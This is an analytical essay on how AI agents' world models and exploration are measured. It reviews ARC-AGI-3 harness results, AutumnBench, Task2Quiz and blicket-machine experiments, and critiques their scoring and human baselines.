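
| Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapted harness |
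|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (June) | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

Each figure comes from a single run, so a difference of a point or two means little.

In the adapted harness, at its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, so it did not succeed by trying everything. The score reflects little of this lead because it is capped once an agent uses 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

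ARC Prize observed that once the leading models understand a game's mechanics, they play about as efficiently as people do. It had expected even a model able to finish the games to need far more exploration than a person. If so, most of the difference between a score of 30% and one of 60% comes from how many levels a model completes, rather than how few actions it uses to complete them.

### Astra's notes

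In the standard harness, a model can keep notes between turns. GPT-6 Astra used them to build a description of each game in its own shorthand. In a game called s5i5, where the player extends, shortens and rotates coloured arms, it wrote "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18)" to record which cell to click for each operation. It recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Its notes for another game combined a turn counter with the player's position, facing direction and what the player was carrying.

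These notes are a written world model, or at least part of one, by the definition in the first section. The list of controls predicts what a click will do, and the plan makes sense only if those predictions hold. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models and found Astra's unusually precise and dense. Opus 5 had already translated games into algebraic notation and written equations for reflections.

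Astra went further when ARC Prize also tested it in PRO-LONG, a harness from outside researchers that lets the model run code. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for the rules of combat and another for the patrols' movements. It used a fourth to compare its predictions with what it then observed. That last program is the most important evidence because it let Astra find out when its model of the game was wrong. In the standard harness, Astra could check its notes only against the game itself.

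In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomed these symbolic models, which he had advocated for nearly a decade, but called their robustness the key open question. Efficient play on 96% of levels is good evidence that the models were accurate where the game required it. But a player can win a level without touching some of its objects, and the score doesn't depend on whether the models describe those objects correctly.

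### Which harness is the fair test?

ARC Prize originally wanted no special harness. It argued that people solve the games without tools or strategic advice, so a generally intelligent system should too. It also wanted to avoid measuring the ingenuity of whoever built the harness.

The technical report describes harnesses that researchers built while they could see only three of the public games. One of them, from Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35, which was also one of the hardest games for people. Neither game was among the three the researchers had seen, so the harness helped a great deal in one unseen game and not at all in another. These results don't really support the conclusion ARC Prize drew from them, that such engineering doesn't carry over to unseen games.

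OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticizes the standard harness for discarding the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and the brief comments it had written with them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold about 42 grids, and some levels take more than that.

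OpenAI then kept the private reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in the result, and the public games are weak evidence, but ARC Prize found a similarly large effect when it ran its own test of Astra on the semi-private games. The effect also appeared with Gemini 4 Argon, so it isn't limited to OpenAI's models.

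Astra's results at different reasoning settings give some idea of where the effect comes from. In the standard harness, its score fell from 62.7% at the highest setting to 17.5% at "low". In the adapted harness, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including "none". At "none" there is no private reasoning to preserve, so the advantage there presumably came from a better record of the game. In the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% at "none", higher than at "low", possibly because a model with no private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

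*OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the news site TNW, argues against the higher number, Astra's 99.9%. It points out that many outlets, including TNW, had compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The proper comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. The article also argues that 99.9% is the score of an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model.

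TNW is right about the comparison, but its second argument also applies to the standard harness. Every language model needs some harness to play, and one that deletes the model's reasoning is no more neutral than one that keeps it. The adapted harness seems fairer for a comparison with people, because human players remembered what they had just been thinking, although they had no notepad. PRO-LONG goes beyond the human conditions, since the players in San Francisco could not write a program to search for a route.

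The standard harness is useful for comparing models from different companies because they all use the same one. But its scores partly reflect how well a model keeps notes. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points in the standard harness, but by only 2.5 when each uses its own provider's memory. Most of the 20.5-point gap may therefore have little to do with how well the two models learn the rules of a game.

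ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels them. According to the website Noqta, Chollet distinguishes between harnesses custom-made for the benchmark, which ARC Prize excludes from its main results, and general settings that any customer can switch on, which it accepts. This distinction is workable but not always clear. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a general-purpose harness, made for ordinary business software, in which Opus 5 scored 99.95%, compared with its official score of 30.2%. The two scores also come from different sets of games, because outside companies have access only to the public ones.

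### Practising for the format

A high score means less if the model or its harness was prepared for the test. Preparing for the public games is trivial. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves, and for this reason it keeps public results off its official leaderboard. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report a score of about 99% for Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, which calls for the same caution because it is also a score on the public games.

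Private games prevent this kind of memorising, but a company can still generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the earlier benchmarks, by design or by accident. Its best evidence is a transcript in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt had not mentioned colours. To make such training less useful, the designers made the private games differ from the public ones and checked that the games differed from each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions.

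The prize competition shows that a system built for these games can make up for using a much smaller model. Entrants had to run their systems offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 &amp; 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that used an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on one graphics card. Each agent tested guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, and the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. Both figures are higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% in the standard harness, but the games and conditions differ, so the scores don't rank the systems against each other.

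Frieder did not train the model on the test games, and the agents still had to discover each game's rules while playing. A system like this has learned how to investigate games of a certain kind, but the score alone can't show how much of that ability would transfer to an environment with a different format.

ARC Prize watches for leaks by comparing public and semi-private scores over time, but a gap between them is a poor warning sign because ARC Prize's documents disagree about which score should be higher. The technical report describes the public games as much easier than the private ones. The current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones and expects higher scores on the semi-private set. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the technical report.

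### What a single action count can reveal

In every game, a player uses some actions to learn the rules and others to carry out a plan. ARC Prize distinguished between the two in its 2025 preview, but RHAE counts them together.

Suppose a level takes 12 actions for someone who already knows the rules, and the human baseline is 20. An agent that also finishes in 20 used at most 8 actions on exploration and mistakes, so it must have explored efficiently and planned well. An agent that finishes in 60 gets 11% of the credit, but you can't tell from the count whether it explored for 48 actions and then played perfectly, or understood the level after three actions and planned badly. High scores are therefore much easier to interpret than low ones. ARC Prize estimates the shortest solution for its games and compares it with human action counts to judge how much exploration people need, but it doesn't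 use this estimate in the score.

A score of zero is even harder to interpret, because the agent has to guess the goal as well as the rules. It can have an accurate model of how everything moves and still not know the goal. It may also have misread the grid. The paper on DiG-bench, another benchmark, objects that such grids test perception. The jump from 0% to 97.1% on the variant of tr87 partly answers this objection, because the same model received its observations in the same format both times.

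The action count also leaves out computation, as the step budget of Atari 100k does. Astra's run at 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. An agent can compute for any length of time before each move, which is a large advantage in these games because they are deterministic. One observation can establish a rule, and a plan that works in the agent's model of the game will work in the game itself if that model is accurate. Unlike with the noisy lamp, an agent never needs to repeat a test in ARC-AGI-3, and the scoring would penalise the extra actions.

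No part of the score requires the agent to predict what an action will do. When Astra finishes a level in half as many actions as a human, its model of the game must have been good enough for the route it took, but we would need a different kind of test to find out what it would have predicted elsewhere in the game.

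## Testing the learned model apart from the task score

An agent can collect every reward and predict every observation correctly without having learned how its environment works. For example, the agent that always turns on both switches to light the lamp may correctly predict "lit" each time, but it can't predict what switch A does alone. Its reward and prediction scores are perfect because they cover only the situations that its own behavior produces.

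Next-frame prediction, a common test of a learned world model, has this weakness whenever the test frames come from the same kind of play as the training frames. A model's predictions can also be accurate but in a form that is useless for anything else. Warrier and colleagues give the example of a system that generates an accurate video of a cook at work but can't turn it into a recipe. Their environment-level queries include whether an agent can reach some state and what an intervention would do. Data from one way of acting may not be enough to answer them.

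### The WorldTest protocol

Warrier and colleagues turned this idea into a protocol called WorldTest, which has two phases. In the interaction phase, the agent explores a base environment that has no goal and gives no reward. It can reset the environment to its starting state as often as it likes, and it decides for itself when to stop. In the test phase, it faces an environment derived from the first one, this time with an explicit objective. Formally, a function τ produces the test:

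τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H)

M is the base environment ⟨S, A, O, T, Ω⟩, and ξ is a parameter that specifies the query, such as which goal the agent must reach. The output is the derived environment M′, a function R that scores the agent's history in M′, and the horizon H, which is the number of steps in the test.

Before exploring, the agent knows what type of test to expect, including the actions it will have and the form of the scoring, but it doesn't know ξ. An agent preparing for a planning test therefore knows that it must reach some goal, but not which one, so it has to learn the environment broadly.

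Only behaviour in the test phase counts, so the same test works for a neural network, a program or a person. Some earlier benchmarks required agents to express their world model in a fixed form, such as predicted pixels or a causal graph, which makes it difficult to compare agents with people. Others let agents explore without reward but then tested them in the same environment.

WorldTest sets no budget for exploration, so it doesn't measure sample efficiency. An agent that explores for 2,000 steps gets the same score as one that explores for 50 if they do equally well in the test.

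### One environment, three tasks

AutumnBench applies the protocol to 43 small grid worlds, most of them 16 × 16 cells, written in a programming language called Autumn. Some resemble board games or Atari games, and others imitate physical processes such as plant growth. In 25 of them, the grid visibly changes even when the agent does nothing, and 17 are stochastic. Each world has three tasks, for a total of 129 problems.

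To illustrate the language, Warrier and colleagues describe a treasure hunt on a 5 × 5 grid. The arrow keys move a grey probe. A blue bar at the top estimates the distance to the nearest treasure, with a random error of up to one unit. Clicking on a hidden treasure turns its cell gold. The three tasks could look like this in the treasure hunt:

- **Masked-frame prediction.** The agent steps through a recording in which a mask covers part of the later frames. It sees the bar shrink as the probe nears one corner, then a click inside the masked corner. It must choose which of six pictures shows what is behind the mask in the last frame. An agent that knows what the bar and the clicks do can infer that a gold cell has appeared there.
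- **Change detection.** The agent plays a version in which one rule changes at some point. For example, the left and right keys might swap once the probe has reached the bottom row. The agent must stop when it notices, then pick out the first frame that differs from what the old rules allow.
- **Planning.** The agent sees a target picture for part of the grid, perhaps with the probe in the bottom right corner, and has to act until the grid matches it. It can no longer reset.

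Masked-frame prediction and planning are scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. Guessing therefore earns 1/6 on masked frames. In change detection, the correct answer t\* is the first step at which the observed history has probability zero under the original rules. A bar reading that is one unit off doesn't qualify, because the old sensor also makes such errors, but a probe that moves left when the agent presses right does. If the agent names step t, its score is

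- 0 if t < t\* − 1,
- 1 if t = t\* − 1 or t = t\*,
- 1.377 / (1 − (t/t\*)·e^(−t/t\*)) − 1.178 if t > t\*.

The penalty depends on how late the answer is relative to the step at which the change occurs. If the change comes at step 10 and the agent names step 20, it scores 0.71. If the change comes at step 100 and the agent names step 110, it scores 0.99. The score never falls below about 0.20, however late the answer.

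Only change detection alters the rules. The other two tasks test the original rules in situations the agent may not have seen.

### The scores of people and models

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and tested five 2025 models. They later added Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model. The table gives scores in percent. The last row shows their baseline agent, which chooses random actions for up to 1,000 steps and guesses on masked frames.

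| Agent | Overall | Change detection | Masked frames | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human aggregate | 90.2 | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9 | 19.8 | 44.2 | 55.8 |
| o3 | 27.5 | 22.2 | 27.9 | 32.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6 | 9.5 | 30.2 | 34.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9 | 20.3 | 25.6 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4 | 11.6 | 25.6 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 15.7 | 7.7 | 19.5 | 20.9 |
| Random play | | | 16.7 | 39.9 |

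People scored highest on all three types of task. More surprisingly, random play reached the planning goal more often than any of the five models from 2025. It needed 679 steps on average, probably far more than the models took, so this doesn't mean that the models planned worse than chance. But a planning score of 35% isn't evidence of a world model when random play, which uses no world model, can reach 40% by taking enough steps.

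Change detection has a similar problem. The random agent triggered the rule change within 1,000 steps with an average probability of 0.80. If it then named the last frame, it would score at least 0.80 × 0.20, or 16%, under the scoring formula, which is more than Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen scored.

On masked frames, the two Gemini models each solved 11 of 43 problems. Guessing would do that well about one time in eleven. Several 2025 models scored so low that it's hard to tell whether they had learned anything useful.

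Warrier and colleagues ranked the models by cost per problem and found that average scores rose with cost in 25 environments and stayed flat or fell in the other 18. Those 18 tend to be either so easy that a few random actions are enough or so hard that they need long chains of reasoning. Because the comparison is between different models, it doesn't show how more reasoning time would affect a single model's score.

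### Who is the human in the comparison?

The 90.2% is meant to represent someone who takes the task seriously, not an average participant. About 20 people attempted each problem, and Warrier and colleagues used the 80th percentile of their scores because online participants vary a lot in effort.

On a task scored 0 or 1, this rule gives the human aggregate full marks once about five of the 20 people succeed. Even if all 20 guessed at random, the aggregate would get full marks on nearly a quarter of the masked-frame problems. The models had one run per problem, so they didn't benefit from this rule. A model with a 30% chance of solving each problem would score about 30% with one run per problem, but about 76% with 20 runs per problem scored by the human rule.

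Real models would gain less than that, because their failures are concentrated in particular environments. In 12 of the 43 environments, no model scored above zero on any task, so extra attempts there wouldn't help. People probably do have a lead, but the table overstates it by an unknown amount. The average participant's score would be a much better comparison.

People and models also worked under different conditions. People saw a coloured grid that updated three to eight times a second, while the models read arrays of colour names and had no time limit. As in the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, the models lost their private reasoning after each turn, but they kept the record of the interaction and a scratchpad for notes.

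Warrier and colleagues tried four prompts on 24 problems to test whether wording affected scores. They concluded that it made a modest difference, typically below 10 points. That holds for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, but Claude 4 Sonnet scored 26.1% with the original prompt and 6.3% with one refined by Anthropic's own prompt-improvement tool. With 24 problems and single runs, much of this gap could be noise, but whether the cause is noise or wording, a model's score could easily have been quite different.

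Warrier and colleagues built an agent with a perfect world model. It had direct access to each environment's program and could simulate the true rules 10,000 times per problem, but it still scored below the human aggregate on every type of task.

In planning, the reason may be that its search stopped at a depth of ten. In the other tasks, randomness is a likely cause. If a cell takes one of four random steps in each of 20 frames, there are about a trillion possible paths, so 10,000 simulations will almost never reproduce the recorded one. A person can watch where the cell goes. AutumnBench therefore tests both the world model and the ability to use it, and we can't tell from a low score which one failed.

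### How people and models explored

Warrier and colleagues attribute the human lead partly to better experiments. A reset helps an agent experiment by letting it repeat a sequence of actions with one change and see what difference the change makes. Doing nothing for a step, which they call a no-op, is also a test because it shows what the environment does by itself.

People reset more often than the models. Resets and no-ops each made up about 12.5% of people's distinct actions. Together, they made up only 11.5% of o3's distinct actions and 2.1% of Claude 4 Sonnet's.

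Warrier and colleagues tested whether people used resets to repeat sequences of actions by comparing the actions just before each reset with those just after it. They measured the longest series of actions that occurs in the same order in both, as a fraction of the sequence length. This fraction averaged 0.637 for people, while the models' averages ranged from 0.188 (o3) to 0.360 (Gemini 2.5 Pro).

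The human interface complicates what looks like good evidence of deliberate replay. It recorded a no-op whenever a person didn't act in time, and the comparison counts no-ops like any other action. Someone who pauses to think before and after a reset will therefore produce two similar sequences without replaying anything. The same problem affects the count of no-ops. The data on resets are more reliable, because hesitating doesn't trigger a reset.

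A third measure, normalised perplexity, describes how varied an agent's recent actions are:

(2^H − 1) / (K − 1)

H is the entropy of the actions in a sliding window, in bits, and K is the number of different actions in that window. If an agent uses four actions equally often, H is 2 and the result is 1. If it presses one key seven times and another once, the result is about 0.46. People's values were lower than the models', both over the whole interaction and at its end. Warrier and colleagues interpret this as a faster move from random trials to purposeful ones. That is plausible, but an agent stuck in a loop would also score low.

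It's more useful to know how much of the environment an agent saw. Each Autumn program contains rules of the form "when this happens, do that", and Warrier and colleagues measured the share of these rules that fired at least once during exploration. The average was 92.5% for people, 82.5% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 78.4% for o3 and 69.3% for Qwen, the lowest of the five. Each model tended to score higher on the test in environments where it triggered more of the rules, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.40.

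A correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation in scores, and some of that may arise because some environments are easier both to explore and to pass. The models had also triggered most of the rules, yet they failed most of the tests. Poor exploration therefore can't be the whole explanation, though triggering a rule once may not give a model enough evidence to identify it.

The models stopped exploring early. Claude 4 Sonnet's complete history averaged 13,271 tokens by the end of the test, or 1.3% of its context window. At one token per cell, about fifty 16 × 16 grids would fit in that many tokens. But longer interactions didn't clearly help in the cases Warrier and colleagues could check. Interaction length had no relation to score for o3 and a weak positive relation for Qwen.

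The study shows only a correlation between resets and learning, because no experiment changed how an agent explored and then measured the effect on its score. Researchers could, for example, give a model the record of a person's exploration and see whether it does better in the test.

### Failing to revise a belief

Warrier and colleagues also attribute the gap to models failing to revise the rules they first inferred. The models often detected that the test contradicted those rules but still answered according to them.

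Claude 4 Sonnet's scratchpad in one environment illustrates the problem. The grid is black except for one blue cell, which moves at random on its own. Sonnet pressed the right arrow, saw the cell move left, and wrote that the controls were reversed. After a few more presses, it wrote that the left key moves the cell right and the other three keys move it left. Near the edge of the grid the movement became "inconsistent", so Sonnet tried the keys again and clicked on some cells. It also checked whether anything moved by itself, but it used the "step" action, which is meant for going through a recording frame by frame. Nothing changed, and it wrote that there was no automatic movement. Its notes from this phase don't mention trying "do nothing", although that was on its list of actions.

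In the test recording, the cell moved while nobody was pressing anything. Sonnet noted that this differed from what it had seen before. Its hypothesis changed from gravity to a vertical oscillation, then to a cycle around the centre, and then to a steady climb, as each new frame contradicted the previous idea. It never proposed that the movement was random.

Sonnet revised its explanation almost every frame but kept wrongly assuming that the movement followed some fixed pattern. A single no-op during exploration would have exposed the first mistake, and a few more would have suggested that the movement was random. So in this case, it is hard to separate failing to revise a belief from failing to run the right test.

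### Why did models do better when outcomes were random?

In the first version of the study, which covered Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, the models did better in stochastic environments than in deterministic ones, though the example above would suggest the opposite. People did about equally well in both.

One likely reason is that the stochastic environments tend to have shorter programs with fewer rules that respond to events, so there is less to learn. Randomness can make a grid world interesting without complicated rules. A fair test would add noise to one environment and leave everything else unchanged.

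How the tasks are built may also matter. In masked-frame prediction, exactly one option must be right however the random events turn out. In change detection, the new rule must produce something that was previously impossible, not just unlikely. In an environment where many things can happen, only a quite drastic change meets this condition, which may make the change easier to spot.

The sets of problems are also small. The final version has 17 stochastic environments (the first had 19), which give 51 problems, compared with 78 from the deterministic environments. For a single model that solves about a quarter of the problems, a difference of up to 15 percentage points between the groups could be due to chance. The steady human result is not very informative because the 80th-percentile rule pushes most scores towards the maximum.

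I would not conclude from any of this that language models cope well with randomness.

### Newer models

Claude Opus 4.6, the only 2026 model in the table, beat the best of the 2025 models by 14 points on masked frames and by 21 on planning, where it was the first to do better than random play. It did not improve on change detection, scoring 19.8% compared with o3's 22.2%. To notice that a rule has changed, an agent must compare what happens with what would have happened under the old rule, and better planning may not help with that.

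Across the six models, AutumnBench scores have a rank correlation of 0.89 with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The correlation with scores on a mathematics competition is only 0.26. Warrier and colleagues take this as a sign that AutumnBench measures something relevant to practical work, although six models is a very small sample.

Opus 4.6 is also far behind the current models. It scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. *Tycho* (2026) reports runs from November 2026 in which newer GPT and Claude models scored between 97% and 100% on the public games without building an explicit world model. Epoch AI, a research group, has models play a board game repeatedly. In its early experiments, models improved little with practice, but since GPT-6 Astra the leading models have averaged above the median human. The human lead on AutumnBench may therefore have shrunk a lot or disappeared.

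### Task2Quiz: asking the agent what it knows

A simpler way to test a world model is to ask the agent questions about the environment after it has finished its tasks. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this with a method called Task2Quiz. Their benchmark has 30 text-based worlds with rooms, doors, containers and keys, 224 tasks and 1,967 questions. The smallest worlds have three to five rooms and the largest have 16 to 20. Locks make some places hard to reach, and some keys and objects are useless distractions.

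The agent first carries out a set of tasks, such as fetching a key from another room. A program selects the tasks so that together their solutions pass through every room the agent can reach and involve every object it can use. It adds one task at a time, choosing the one that covers the most new rooms and objects. The agent then answers five types of questions: where an object is, which rooms connect, in which direction one room lies from another, which key fits which lock, and what state an object is in, such as whether a box is locked.

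The answer key depends on what the agent did. If the agent never went into the kitchen, it could not have learned that the apple is there, so the correct answer to "Where is the apple?" is "non-answerable". The quiz score is the share of all questions, including non-answerable ones, that the agent answers correctly.

The table shows the results, in percent, for agents without a separate memory system.

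| Model | Tasks completed | Quiz score | Location | Connections | Direction | Keys and locks | Object states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8 | 50.2 | 62.5 | 51.7 | 45.7 | 43.5 | 35.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8 | 54.3 | 68.4 | 59.5 | 53.1 | 49.4 | 27.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2 | 52.4 | 62.9 | 56.4 | 53.3 | 38.2 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4 | 58.6 | 63.4 | 69.9 | 58.9 | 44.3 | 43.7 |

Liu and colleagues found that the model that completed the most tasks had the lowest quiz score, and the one that completed the fewest had the highest. GLM-4.6 completed every task in the small worlds and far fewer in the large ones, but its quiz score hardly changed. They conclude that completing tasks in a world is different from knowing how it works.

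The quiz score is a poor measure of what an agent knows. An agent that never left the first room and answered "non-answerable" to every question would get nearly all of them right, because it had no chance to learn anything. Qwen3-32B failed two thirds of its tasks, so it probably saw less of each world, and its high quiz score may partly reward it for admitting ignorance. Liu and colleagues checked where the correct answers came from and found that models often earned credit this way on questions about connections and directions. Recognising what one doesn't know is valuable, but it should be scored separately.

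Liu and colleagues also compared agents that kept their full history with agents that used one of three memory systems, which store and retrieve selected information. With all three open models, the full history gave the best task results. On the quiz, the memory system A-MEM scored slightly higher than the full history with DeepSeek (54.6 against 54.3) and Qwen (60.3 against 58.6), but all three memory systems scored lower than the full history with GLM-4.6. Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker results to summaries losing fine detail, which Li and colleagues also suspected in Learn2Play Bench.

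Their main conclusion is that too little exploration holds agents back more than poor memory does. Agents did best on locations, which they can often learn from a single observation, and worst on object states, which they can learn only by trying something, such as opening a box. The tasks gave agents no reason to try anything unnecessary, and the instructions for this stage didn't mention a quiz.

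The explanation is reasonable, but the scores don't establish it. An agent that never tried the box should answer "non-answerable" and get the point, so a lack of exploration can't by itself lower the score. The low marks on object states mean agents either gave definite answers without evidence or had the evidence and answered wrong. Liu and colleagues report that models did badly on both the answerable and the non-answerable questions of this type. To measure exploration directly, a benchmark could count how many questions each agent's actions had made answerable, before asking it any of them.

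## Choosing actions that reveal the rules

Judging an agent's choice of tests requires knowing how much the agent could expect to learn from each test before seeing the outcome. The standard measure of this is expected information gain.

### What a test is worth

Let F be the unknown rule, x a test and y its outcome. The expected information gain of x is

G(x) = H[p(F)] − Σ_y p(y | x) · H[p(F | x, y)]

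H is entropy, which is log₂ n bits for n equally likely rules. The formula is the uncertainty before the test minus the average uncertainty after it, with each outcome weighted by its probability.

The lamp without noise has four equally likely rules, so the agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty.

| Test | Rules left if the lamp lights | Rules left if it stays dark | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
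| Only A on | A alone, either | B alone, both needed | 1 bit |
| Only B on | B alone, either | A alone, both needed | 1 bit |
| Both on | all four | (cannot happen) | 0 bits |
| Both off | (cannot happen) | all four | 0 bits |

With only A on, each outcome has probability ½ and leaves two possible rules, or 1 bit of uncertainty. The gain is therefore 2 − (½ × 1 + ½ × 1) = 1 bit. After either outcome, turning on only B separates the two remaining rules, so these two tests always identify the rule. No strategy can guarantee an answer with fewer tests, because a test with two possible outcomes provides at most 1 bit.

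Calculating the ideal action requires a complete list of possible rules and a probability for each, and few environments come with such a list. The hidden rule of an ARC-AGI-3 game could be almost anything a designer can program, so nobody can say which first move is ideal. Studies of richer environments rely on rougher evidence, such as how often an agent resets in AutumnBench, or how well it does when someone else picks the experiments.

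### Blicket machines

Blicket machines are simple enough for the exact calculation. Any subset of N objects could be causal, under either a conjunctive or a disjunctive rule, so there are 2^(N+1) possible explanations. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned the machine into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them causal, so an agent faced 32 or 512 explanations. In each of up to 32 steps, the agent put one object on the machine or took one off, and saw whether the light was on. It then reread its full history and said whether each object was a blicket.

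For comparison, they built an agent that computes G(x) for every available move and takes the best one. It looks only one step ahead, so it isn't strictly optimal, but it narrowed the explanations down to one every time and answered every question correctly.

The language models, which included GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models, did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse under the conjunctive rule. Some of them, including DeepSeek's reasoning model, sometimes eliminated explanations more slowly than an agent making random moves. The four-object version is a weak test of how well an agent chooses actions, since it could try all 16 combinations in 15 moves. Across models and prompts in the eight-object version, an agent's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the information it had gathered, but only 0.33 with the number of different combinations it had tried.

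GX-Chen and colleagues also gave the models a history collected by the ideal agent. Under the conjunctive rule, every model then answered better, so the models' own poor tests had caused some of their errors. But only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score, and the others still drew wrong conclusions despite having all the evidence they needed. DeepSeek's model had itself sometimes explored worse than chance, so a model can be good at inferring the rule without being good at choosing tests.

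The models' preference for disjunctive rules could harm both steps, because the value of a test depends on what the agent already believes. Suppose an agent gives "both needed" a probability of 1% and each of the other three rules for the lamp 33%. It turns on only A, and the lamp stays dark. An agent without this bias would now expect to gain one bit of information from testing B. The biased agent is already 97% sure that B alone lights the lamp, so it expects to gain only 0.19 bits and may stop testing. Stopping is reasonable given its beliefs, but its conclusion will be wrong if the lamp needs both switches.

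To counter the bias, GX-Chen and colleagues had the model write its candidate rules as short Python functions. They discarded duplicates, treated the remaining functions as equally likely and told the model to choose actions that would eliminate as many as possible. The software ran each function against the observations and dropped those that didn't match. Starting with more functions, up to 96, improved both exploration and answers, and the gap between the two kinds of rule closed. This method doesn't need a list of rules from the benchmark's designers, so it could work in richer environments, but it can't find a rule the model never proposes.

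#### A newer comparison with people

Samiei and colleagues tested 306 adults and six language models on their four-object machine. The models and 102 of the adults could test any combination of objects and stop when they liked. The other adults saw the results of someone else's tests. A trial counted as fully correct if the answer named exactly the causal objects and the right kind of rule.

| | Conjunctive, fully correct | Disjunctive, fully correct | Tests per correct conjunctive trial |
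|---|---|---|---|
| People choosing their own tests | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 12.0 |

Samiei and colleagues conclude that models still lag behind the best human explorers on conjunctive rules. But they selected the six "top humans" for each rule for their perfect answers, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. GPT-5 was right more often than the full group of people who chose their own tests (92% against 67%) and used slightly fewer tests. The other five models did worse than people, most of them much worse.

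Running fewer tests is not always better. Distinguishing among 32 explanations takes 5 bits of information, so even an excellent tester needs about five tests. Under the conjunctive rule, people averaged 9.6 tests overall and 11.2 when they succeeded. This implies that those who failed averaged only about six, so many of them probably stopped too soon.

To track efficiency, Samiei and colleagues counted the explanations that remained after each test and computed log₂(N before / N after). This measures the information a test actually gave, which depends partly on luck. For example, if a participant starts with a single object and the machine lights up, about 10 of the 32 explanations remain, a gain of 1.7 bits. If the machine stays dark, about 22 remain, a gain of 0.5 bits. The expected gain, averaged over both outcomes by their probability, is about 0.9 bits. Starting with two objects is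 slightly better because it splits the explanations almost exactly in half. But changing two things at once was worthless with the two-switch lamp, so whether an agent should change one thing at a time depends on the problem.

People needed more tests for conjunctive rules than for disjunctive ones (9.6 against 6.4), which Samiei and colleagues attribute to the greater ambiguity of conjunctive evidence. But GX-Chen and colleagues' ideal agent needed about the same number of moves for both, so some of the extra tests may be due to which tests people choose. Young children in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) showed almost no difference, averaging 12.45 actions with conjunctive machines and 12.39 with disjunctive ones.

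In the same experiment, Samiei and colleagues paired each person who chose tests with another who only watched those tests and their outcomes. Under the conjunctive rule, 69% of the choosers named the right objects, compared with 45% of the watchers. One explanation is that choosers test the ideas they are considering at that moment, so each outcome helps them judge those ideas.

#### Tests that could prove a guess wrong

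People often test only cases that fit their current guess. In the psychologist Peter Wason's classic task, participants learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule. Many guess "even numbers going up by two", try 8, 10, 12, and never discover that any rising sequence fits. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) tests language models for the same habit, using number sequences and blicket machines. The model alternates between guessing and testing for 45 turns, and its score is the number of tests that don't fit its guess divided by the number that do.

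A low ratio is a warning sign, but the ratio doesn't measure information. An agent could learn everything or nothing at any ratio. Suppose it guesses that only switch A lights the lamp. Of the two tests that fit this guess, turning on only A gives one bit of information and turning on both switches gives none. Of the two that don't fit, turning on only B gives one bit and leaving both off gives none.

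### When exploring costs reward

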